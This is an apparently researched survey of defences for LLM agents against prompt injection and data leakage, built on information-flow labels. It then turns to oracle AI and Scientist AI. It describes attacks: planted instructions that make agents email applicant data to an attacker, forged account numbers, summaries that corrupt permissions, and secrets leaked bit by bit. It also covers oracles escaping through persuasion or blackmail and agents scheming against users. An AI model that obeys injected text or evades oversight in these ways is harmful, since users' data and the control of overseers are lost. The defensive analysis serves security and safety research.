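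Every piece of information has a trust label, and a result made from several pieces gets the label of the least trustworthy one. If the executor appends a medical study from an outside database to a hospital's own clinical notes, the combined file is untrusted and the planner can't read it.

The monitor filters each item separately. Suppose a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues and one from an attacker. The planner can read only the colleagues' emails, which lets it decide whether to send the notification. This is more flexible than hiding every result, but it adds the labels to the trusted base. If an attacker took over a colleague's account, the monitor would let emails from that account through.

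Wu and colleagues prove a version of noninterference for the plan. Let q be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and Q₁ and Q₂ two collections of information that contain the same trusted items but may differ in everything else. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

The equation uses probabilities because a language model may give different answers to the same input. The attacker's text doesn't change the probability of any possible plan. This property is stricter than CaMeL's control-flow integrity, which allows untrusted data to determine which branch runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model works, so it still applies when a developer replaces the model.

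The equation doesn't obviously cover one return path. The planner receives each step's success or failure status, because it has to produce a new step after a failure. If an attacker's file can make a step fail, the file affects what the planner does next. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stop components from working, and the guarantee depends on that exclusion.

Like the dual-LLM pattern, f-secure protects the plan but not the values in it. An attacker can still influence the data the agent processes, such as the content of a summary it emails to a colleague.

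### Prompt Flow Integrity and asking the user

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) also hides untrusted data from its planner, but it lets the user make exceptions. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, object that f-secure never lets untrusted data influence the plan, even when the user wants it to. If a user asks an agent to find an installation guide online and follow it, strict isolation prevents the agent from carrying out the request, because doing so requires a decision based on untrusted text.

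PFI divides the work between a trusted agent with full permissions and an untrusted agent with few or none. The trusted agent sees references such as DATA0 in place of untrusted text. PFI asks for the user's approval in two situations:

- the trusted agent is about to use untrusted data in a sensitive action, such as sending an email, or in its final answer;
- the trusted agent asks to read untrusted text as instructions, as with the installation guide.

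The approval request shows the text, where it came from, and what the agent intends to do with it. If the user approves, PFI treats the text as trusted from then on.

Kim and colleagues measured how many tasks each design completed without an attack succeeding. They used a modified version of AgentDojo with added attacks that plant false data, and a set of file-management tasks based on another benchmark, AgentBench.

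| Tasks completed securely | Undefended agent | f-secure | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, modified | 12.4% | 40.2% | 61.9% |
| AgentBench file tasks | 0% | 10.5% | 68.4% |

This comparison favours PFI. The version of f-secure tested was PFI with some features turned off, and many of the attacks used false data, which f-secure doesn't claim to stop. The comparison also counted an attack as blocked whenever PFI warned the user, because the user might refuse. A user who approves everything would get much less protection than these results suggest.

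PFI needed user approval 1.49 times per AgentDojo task on average, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that requires approval before every tool call. At that rate, a user with 20 such tasks a day would still get about 30 requests. PFI also used 91% more tokens than the undefended agent on AgentDojo and 254% more on the file tasks.

When PFI failed at tasks that the undefended agent could do, the trusted agent had usually mishandled the references, for example by using an invalid one. Better models may fix this. PFI's labels also fail to protect secrets, because they record only whether data is trustworthy. A stranger's email may be both untrusted and private. If a developer lets the untrusted agent search the web, which PFI permits, the agent could reveal the email through its search terms.

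### When one agent gives instructions to another

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL, and found that it isn't.

They asked a coordinating agent to message Julie on Slack with a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them. Neither agent's plan changed. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. CaMeL treats requests from a coordinating agent as trusted, just like requests from a user, so the third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

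Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that control-flow integrity can fail in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, as long as agents can pass on what their tools return. This holds even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. The summary for Julie therefore has to be sent as a variable, with its labels attached. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, switching to multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

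In multi-CaMeL, the coordinating agent's program can still use what the other agents return. Delegation Risk Framework's *Coordinator Constraints* proposes a stricter rule, in which commands pass from a strategy layer to a tactics layer and then to an execution layer, and only a report of "completed" or "failed" comes back. The rule is mainly meant to address the risk that coordinating agents might scheme against their users. *Coordinator Constraints* argues that two-way communication lets layers bargain with each other and adapt over time, and that one-way communication is easier to check, but it reports no tests.

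A status report with two possible values carries at most one bit, apart from anything a lower layer can signal through its timing. That limits what a scheming layer could pass up, but it also gives the strategy layer very little information. If the strategy layer names a file that doesn't exist, it gets the same "failed" as for a broken network connection, with nothing to indicate whether it should correct the name or try again.

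## FIDES and the tracking of labels on data

CaMeL and f-secure keep untrusted text away from the planner from the start. FIDES begins with an ordinary agent, whose planner reads each tool result before choosing the next step, and labels everything the agent handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built the system at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy and allows or refuses the call. This check is based on where the data came from and doesn't involve detecting malicious text.

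### How labels combine

Every item carries one label for confidentiality and one for integrity. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. A more detailed version replaces "secret" with a list of the people who may read the item. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both items were.

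The same rule applies to the planner's context, which is everything in the conversation that the model reads before producing its next output. The context's label is the most restrictive combination of all the labels in it. Any tool call the model proposes inherits this label, because FIDES cannot precisely trace which parts of the context influenced the model. FIDES thus applies the low-water-mark policy of the 1977 MITRE report to a conversation.

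The labels come from the tools. A search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, for example, while a web search returns public, untrusted data. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- a consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted;
- a call that sends information may go ahead only if everyone who would receive the information is allowed to read it.

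The second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a successful attack can leak.

### One email makes the context untrusted

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise two recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. A colleague, Ana, sent the first email to the user and the manager, and a stranger sent the second to the user alone. The company treats email from colleagues as trusted.

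| Step | Trust label of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads Ana's email | Trusted | The user, Ana and the manager |
| The agent reads the stranger's email | Untrusted | The user |
| The agent proposes to email the summary to the manager | Untrusted | The user |

The email to the manager fails both policies. The call is untrusted, and the manager isn't on the list of readers because the stranger's email went only to the user. The result is the same whether the stranger wrote an attack or a harmless question about the project. For the rest of the conversation, the agent can't take any consequential action, even one unrelated to the stranger's email.

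### Keeping the context clean

FIDES avoids this by checking each tool result before the planner sees it. If a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The idea comes from Willison's dual-LLM pattern, but FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would have this effect. In a list of bank transactions, the planner can still see the amounts and dates, which the bank supplies, but not the descriptions, which other people write.

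The email task now takes three steps:

1. The planner requests the emails and receives the names of two variables.
2. It asks a quarantined model to summarise them. FIDES stores the summary in a third variable, whose label combines those of the emails.
3. It calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the third variable. FIDES inserts the summary just before the call.

The planner's context is still trusted, so the decision to send an email and the choice of recipient are trusted too. The summary is untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message. An instruction in the stranger's email could still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary. A policy that required every argument to be trusted would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from ever sending a summary of a stranger's email.

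### Declassification and endorsement

The summary still has the wrong list of readers. The manager is not permitted to read the stranger's email, even though the user has asked the agent to send the manager a summary of it. To complete the task, the system has to make an exception.

Declassification deliberately lowers a secrecy label so that more people may receive the data. Endorsement deliberately raises a trust label so that the data may influence more decisions. Both let information flow against the one-way rule, as the downgrader in a military system does, and whatever performs them becomes part of the trusted base.

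In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send email to people outside the reader list if the decision to send came from a trusted context. Under this policy the summary can go to the manager, because the decision depends only on the user's request. A stranger's email can't trigger such a release, but it might still affect the contents, since the quarantined model reads both emails and could copy a detail the user didn't expect into the summary.

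Endorsement matters when the planner has to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check some emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict the answer to true or false. Software enforces the restriction while the model generates its answer. The answer the planner reads is still untrusted, but the policy may accept it because a single true or false can't contain an instruction.

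The formula for a choice among web pages applies here too. A yes/no answer carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a choice among three tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, which lets a policy treat a yes/no answer differently from free text. But the label doesn't include the number of answers, so a context with 256 yes/no answers has the same type label as a context with one, even though the 256 answers together could reveal a 256-bit key. A policy that declassifies short answers would need a separate limit on how many the planner may request.

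The limit also applies only to what the planner reads. In the calendar example, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants from the email and stores them in a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The stranger can decide with one bit whether the event exists, and can choose its details freely.

### What the guarantee covers

FIDES uses a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, because in practice it would forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Systems for tracking data in phones and web browsers also use explicit secrecy.

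Explicit secrecy requires that, if the agent's sequence of tool calls is held fixed, changing the secrets does not change anything an outsider can see. Formally, let g be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ contain the same public data but possibly different secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also contain the same public data.

A sequence that copies a confidential contract to a public web page fails this test, because a different contract would produce a different page. But the agent in the earlier example, which opens a public legal website only if a contract contains a penalty clause, would pass. The test holds the steps fixed, so the agent opens the same page whatever the contract says. Explicit secrecy therefore does not cover Denning's implicit flows.

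The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- the labels are correct, and the system knows which data each tool can read and change;
- the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy;
- the model always gives the same output for the same input, which commercial models often don't;
- the attacker can't use timing or the size of network messages, which the formal model leaves out.

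Correct labels may be hard to get. FIDES can infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely since.

### Task completion and attacks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared it with an ordinary agent, both with and without label checks, and averaged five runs. With no attacks, the agents using o1 completed the following shares of tasks:

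| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four types, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, compared with 44% for the ordinary agent under the same checks. Hiding data in variables therefore recovers a good part of the performance lost to the checks, but an agent with no protection completed about 84%. With GPT-4o, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks fell from 16 percentage points to 8, partly because GPT-4o often confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the policy allows many travel tools even in an untrusted context, so hiding data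 made the work harder for little benefit.

Several banking tasks failed as intended because they ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks are meant to prevent. In one run, the agent completed a task that the checks should have blocked. The user had asked it to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its amount, which was trusted, and changed the password. This broke no rule, but the agent had ignored the payment's hidden description, which was relevant evidence.

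In the security tests, which used GPT-4o, AgentDojo counted 160 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without checks, and Costa and colleagues judged 152 of them to be real. FIDES with its checks turned off let 21 real attacks through, because the planner could open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues read the records and judged that none were real.

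They mostly had sound reasons for rejecting attack successes reported in these tests. For example, AgentDojo had counted a call as a success even though the policy blocked it. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a planted recommendation for a particular hotel. They don't claim that FIDES stops these attacks, but a user who books the hotel has still been misled.

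The labels were also unusually favourable, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which guaranteed that the labels covered every attack. A company would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where an attacker will write. Their tests also left out the restriction on answer types, so they provide no evidence about endorsing yes/no answers.

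### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that label tracking is easy to get wrong, and gives two examples from CaMeL. In the first, a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program takes that branch. If the program skips the branch, the unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL leaves it marked as public.

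The second leak is in the code that retries a failed program. Whether CaMeL's policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Most tracking systems allow a single bit of this kind to leak, but CaMeL's retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so nothing stops the bits from adding up to the whole secret. This breaks the assumption that labels follow the data everywhere it has an effect.

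Garby and colleagues criticize the scope of FIDES's guarantee, which covers any set of tools but only one agent loop, so a developer who wants a different control structure can't rely on it. They call the guarantee noninterference in their introduction and explicit secrecy later on, and the second term is correct. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest for agents that write and run code, because such agents can easily turn data into control decisions.

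LLMbda is a small programming language for building agents. It labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. A program can copy or clear a conversation and run code that a model writes, so a developer can build a quarantined model from these parts instead of relying on a fixed architecture.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run model-written code. The proof allows for random model outputs and for programs that never finish. Suppose two runs differ only in their protected inputs and fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂. The probabilities of what an observer sees can then differ, in total, by at most

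(d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2.

The difference is at most 3% if one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, and zero if both always finish. LLMbda achieves this by stopping any program that is about to change a public conversation based on a secret, which also stops some harmless programs.

In LLMbda, a program raises trust labels with an explicit endorsement command, which a reviewer can find in the code. A second theorem shows that no use of this command can cause a secret to leak. The command can still let an attacker's data influence a decision, because its purpose is to allow untrusted data to affect decisions.

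A computer checked the proofs using Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The proofs cover the software that calls the model, which is also written in Lean. They treat tools and data sources as part of the program, so they do not cover a real bank or mail server. They also depend on developers to label data correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. It tests its program in a simulated environment, where it can make mistakes and retry without touching untrusted data, before running it for real. On AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Much of Randori's lead over CaMeL with checks on comes from endorsement, which Randori's planner can write into its program before it sees any untrusted data. When Garby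 and colleagues removed this ability, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Randori had endorsed the file's contents, and it blocked the attack when run without endorsement.

These security figures are weak evidence for the value of label checks, because CaMeL also resisted nearly every attack with its checks off. With MiMo-v2.5, it resisted 138 of the 141 harder attacks without them. (One passage by Garby and colleagues could be taken to mean that 138 attacks succeeded, but their results table counts attacks resisted.) LLMbda's proofs are a stronger argument for it.

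### Labels that last from one request to the next

FIDES tracks labels within one task, but many assistants save information for later tasks. In the invoice example from Girrens and Wang, if the agent saves the false account number on Monday without its label, there is no record when the policy is applied on Tuesday that the number came from an outsider.

The SPA system stores each saved result with its label. When the user makes a new request, the planner sees only a description of each saved result, such as "details of the Acme invoice". The planner wrote this description before any tool returned data. If the new plan needs the result, SPA retrieves it during execution and restores its original label.

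SPA also covers implicit flows, which explicit secrecy does not. The planner writes a complete plan in a simple language with six kinds of step, and SPA checks every branch before it runs anything. If a condition depends on a secret, SPA treats every step in both branches as secret, so it would reject the plan that opens a public website only when a contract has a penalty clause. Checking both branches also avoids CaMeL's mistake about skipped branches. If SPA rejects a plan, it ends the request without telling the planner why, since the planner could use the reason to adjust the plan until it passed.

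To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, the label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, and about 45% of runs ended because SPA rejected a plan. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time, versus 95.4% without the checks. Hiding the saved data from the planner therefore did little harm. As in the single-request tests, the trust checks caused most of the loss, and SPA has no endorsement mechanism for relaxing them.

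Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with the checks and 0.3% without. At least two of the successes AgentDojo counted with the checks were runs in which SPA had rejected the plans. Even when Girrens and Wang let the planner read the saved data directly, the rate was only 0.6%. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's standard attack hardly tests delayed injection, so these results don't show how SPA would handle an attack designed to wait for a later request.

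### When an agent summarises its own history

When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, many agents compact it by having a model write a summary and continuing from that. The summary mixes the user's words with text from emails, web pages and possibly attackers. Under FIDES's rules, it would inherit the most restrictive label of everything it drew on, which would be safe but would leave the agent able to do little afterwards.

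Products don't necessarily track where text came from. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the agent inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user.

This matters for defences that work out what an agent may do from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one called Progent, in which a model reads the request and writes a list of permitted tool calls. They didn't test FIDES or other systems that label data. Progent relies on text in the user's position being what the user said, which compaction makes untrue. The researchers had Progent write a new list for each request because the agent completed 41 of 60 follow-up tasks that way, but only 7 with a list fixed at the start.

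In simulated banking tasks, Progent's permissions were compared before and after a summary was put in the user's position. The new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When the same summaries were supplied as tool results, the permissions didn't change in any of 28 cases. In a separate test that let the agent act, it completed the attacker's goal in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence.

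More capable models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but they rarely marked planted data. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and a false notice gave a different one. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the false account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and in 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

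Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a defence allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged record. If the defence sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of text the defence receives with a genuine record and with a forged one. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the defence accepts 90% of genuine records, it must accept at least 80% of forgeries.

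They solve this by keeping a separate record of who said what. The system attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the messages word for word through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but Progent reads only the tagged messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits nothing. Fei and colleagues prove that an attacker can then block the agent but can't change its permissions, provided that the keys stay secret and the system correctly identifies the user's messages. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action went through.

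The tags have the same limit as other labels that record only where data came from. Text the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a document gives, the tags can't show whether the document is genuine.

### Enforcing the rules in the database

All of these systems depend on each agent's developer to include the tracking. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes moving it into the database, so that an administrator can write a rule once and apply it to every agent that queries the data. Ordinary access control decides who may read a table, but these rules also take into account which rows contributed to each row of the answer.

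To limit prompt injection, for example, every row gets a mark showing whether someone has checked it for malicious text. Rows written by users or agents start out unchecked. When an agent sends a query, a program called FlowGuard rewrites it so that the database leaves out any result that draws on an unchecked row. Marking a row as checked is a form of endorsement, so the protection depends on how good the check is, and the check might be as simple as a search for suspicious patterns.

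Summers and colleagues measured FlowGuard's speed but did not test its resistance to attacks. On a set of standard database queries with one simple rule, FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries, and its overhead was at least ten times lower than that of methods that record the full history of each result. FlowGuard's rules apply only inside the database. Once an agent has combined a query result with an email or a web page, another mechanism has to track the labels, which Summers and colleagues leave for future research.

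## Scientist AI and other systems that only answer questions

FIDES, CaMeL and similar designs restrict AI agents that can act. A more drastic option is to build an advanced AI that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea, known as oracle AI, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Like the quarantined model in CaMeL, an oracle only answers questions, but it would be far more capable and people would act on its answers.

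In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the box around the oracle is perfect, so that it can affect the world only through its answers. Citing the 2012 paper, they warn that a capable oracle with its own goals might still win its release through those answers alone, by pretending to be benevolent, bribing or blackmailing its operators, or giving answers whose indirect effects eventually free it.

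### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can do harm without trying to escape. Suppose a bank owes its customers $100 million, holds $20 million in cash and has lent out the rest. In an ordinary month, customers withdraw $5 million, and the bank has a 1% chance of failing. An oracle now publishes its estimate of that chance.

If the oracle estimates a 1% chance that the bank will fail, customers do nothing unusual and the estimate is right. If it estimates 99.9%, customers try to withdraw $40 million and the bank runs out of cash. The bank then fails unless it is rescued, which happens one time in a thousand, so this estimate is right too.

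Suppose the oracle's designers penalise it by the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When an estimate p is correct, the average penalty is p × (1 − p), which gives

- 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the calm forecast;
- 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 for the alarming one.

The alarming forecast gets about a tenth of the penalty because the bank run it causes makes the outcome almost certain. Training an oracle for accuracy could therefore teach it to cause bank runs, even though nobody rewarded it for harming banks.

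*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may word it in a way that helps it come true. But people who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that leads someone to prevent them.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's solution is to score the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. In the version he published with O'Rourke, it works as follows:

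1. The oracle gives an answer, o, about some measurable quantity, F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. It does so with a small probability, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

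With the squared-error penalty, the oracle's average reward after an erasure, E, is

−Var(F | E) − (mean(F | E) − o)².

The first term measures how widely F varies, and the second measures how far the answer is from the average value of F. A hidden answer can't change F because nobody reads it, so the oracle can improve only the second term. It does best by reporting the average value that F would have if nobody saw the answer.

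In the bank example, a hidden forecast of 99.9% causes no run, so the bank still has a 1% chance of failing and the average penalty is about 0.99 instead of 0.01. Manipulating readers doesn't increase the oracle's reward either, because the reward is fixed at zero by the time they read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward. The design blocks the path from the effects of a published answer back to the oracle's score.

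This scoring rule removes the reward for influencing readers, but the answer can still influence them. If the bank would have a 30% chance of failing without any forecast, the oracle will report 30%, and customers who read that may start a run. The operators have to decide whether to publish the answer, and the scoring rule doesn't help with that.

The argument also assumes that the oracle can't interfere with the random process or the scoring system, and that it pursues the reward its designers chose. Training might instead produce a system with some other goal, and zero reward would not discourage that system.

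### What the hidden answers cost

The oracle learns only from erasures, when its answer is hidden from the operators. If the system hides one answer in 100, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. Someone also has to find out the truth in each of those 1,000 cases. Operators who ask whether a medical treatment will work must be prepared to test it without seeing the oracle's prediction.

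When an oracle's answer is erased, operators can't safely replace it by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the design removes.

Published answers may also be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the system hid a prediction, the company made its normal profit. When the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would normally make 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the actual profit to

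0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published answers, which users read, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Operators then lose no real answers, but they depend more on the model being right about what would happen if nobody read the answer.

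### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the oracle must choose from a fixed list of answers that the operators consider safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or every message too short to persuade anyone to release the oracle. As with a choice among web pages, the number of answers on the list sets the maximum number of bits in each answer.

People read the answer, act on it and then score it. For example, the operators might ask which of N companies' shares will do best next week and give the oracle a reward of

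(N − r) ÷ (N − 1),

where r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 11 companies, first place earns 1, third place earns 0.8 and last place earns nothing.

If an oracle is scored after people have acted, they can ask it questions that would be difficult for a counterfactual oracle. To find out which research project deserves funding, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective.

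But it also brings back self-fulfilling predictions, since investors may buy a share just because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on which answer is announced. "Will this bank fail?" is a bad question even for an oracle that can say only yes or no, because a "yes" could start a bank run.

Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades someone to release them both. A single oracle could spread such a message over several answers if its reward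 depended on all of them together, so the operators must reward each answer separately.

### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's motives and try to leave it nothing to gain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his colleagues instead want to build a predictor with no motives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes their two-part design, which they call Scientist AI.

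The world model produces theories that could explain the available data. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a factor that favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves this factor, so a theory that needs 10 more bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without them.

The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a question X and a possible answer Y,

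P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over all theories T. Nobody can enumerate every theory, so in practice a neural network would approximate the result.

Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that X is true" and "X is true" as different statements. The first is something it has observed, and the second is a possible explanation with its own probability. Bengio and his colleagues hope this distinction will prevent it from repeating human errors or adopting goals that people express in writing.

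Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, could only output probabilities, and would keep no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask it what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. This is Armstrong's idea expressed as a question rather than a scoring rule.

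### Using it to check other systems

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action breaks one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts that an action is harmless, and the other gives it a 40% chance of causing harm. The average is 20%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the action, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would approve it.

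*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why anyone would then use the untrusted AI, when the trusted guardrail is just as capable and probably costs about as much to run. The second paper's theorems also rule out using a weaker guardrail, by showing that it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. The objection is weaker if people insist on using a powerful agent anyway, which is the case Bengio and his colleagues had in mind.

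### Withheld facts that a system can work out

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests leaving any mention of the AI out of the questions, so that it can't learn about its own situation from them. But a capable reasoner can work out a fact that has been withheld. If a system receives the number 8,051 but a filter removes every document that gives its prime factors, the system can still calculate that they are 83 and 97. A restriction on incoming data can't block this logical information, because the system gets it from computation instead of observation.

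A system could also infer a lot about its operators from their questions and from general knowledge of human behaviour, even if it had no other data about them. In online comments on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that a sufficiently powerful system would probably also form hypotheses about itself.

A possible remedy is an overseer that vetoes any computation whose result would reveal too much about the operators. One weakness is that the system can infer from a veto that the computation was informative. A result that seemed harmless when the overseer approved it may also prove revealing after more analysis. The system may be able to manipulate people without modelling them in much detail. The most serious problem is that the system must predict what people will accept to find solutions they consider useful, so an overseer strict enough to stop it from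 modelling people would also prevent most useful work.

### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany €100 million.

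In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It requires that training never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how well their predictions did after release. Data therefore flows one way in training, with a fixed dataset shaping the predictor and no feedback from the effects of its answers.

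The effects of a system's answers can still reach a later version, because developers may record them and include them in its training data. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on fixed data gives the current predictor no reward for influencing its successor's data. Their argument covers one training run at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when each version's answers help shape the next version's data.

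They also handle self-fulfilling predictions differently from Armstrong. A published probability q should satisfy

q = Q(event | we publish q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In other words, the prediction should still be right after people have read it. If the same rule is applied to the company that would normally make 6, the published figure should be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the bank example, both 1% and 99.9% satisfy the rule. A separate program then chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect, such as which prediction would cause less harm. This can make published answers more accurate than a counterfactual oracle's, but the choice between two futures now depends on that program and on the predictor's estimates of harm.

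The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with a guardrail in place. It states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

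The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

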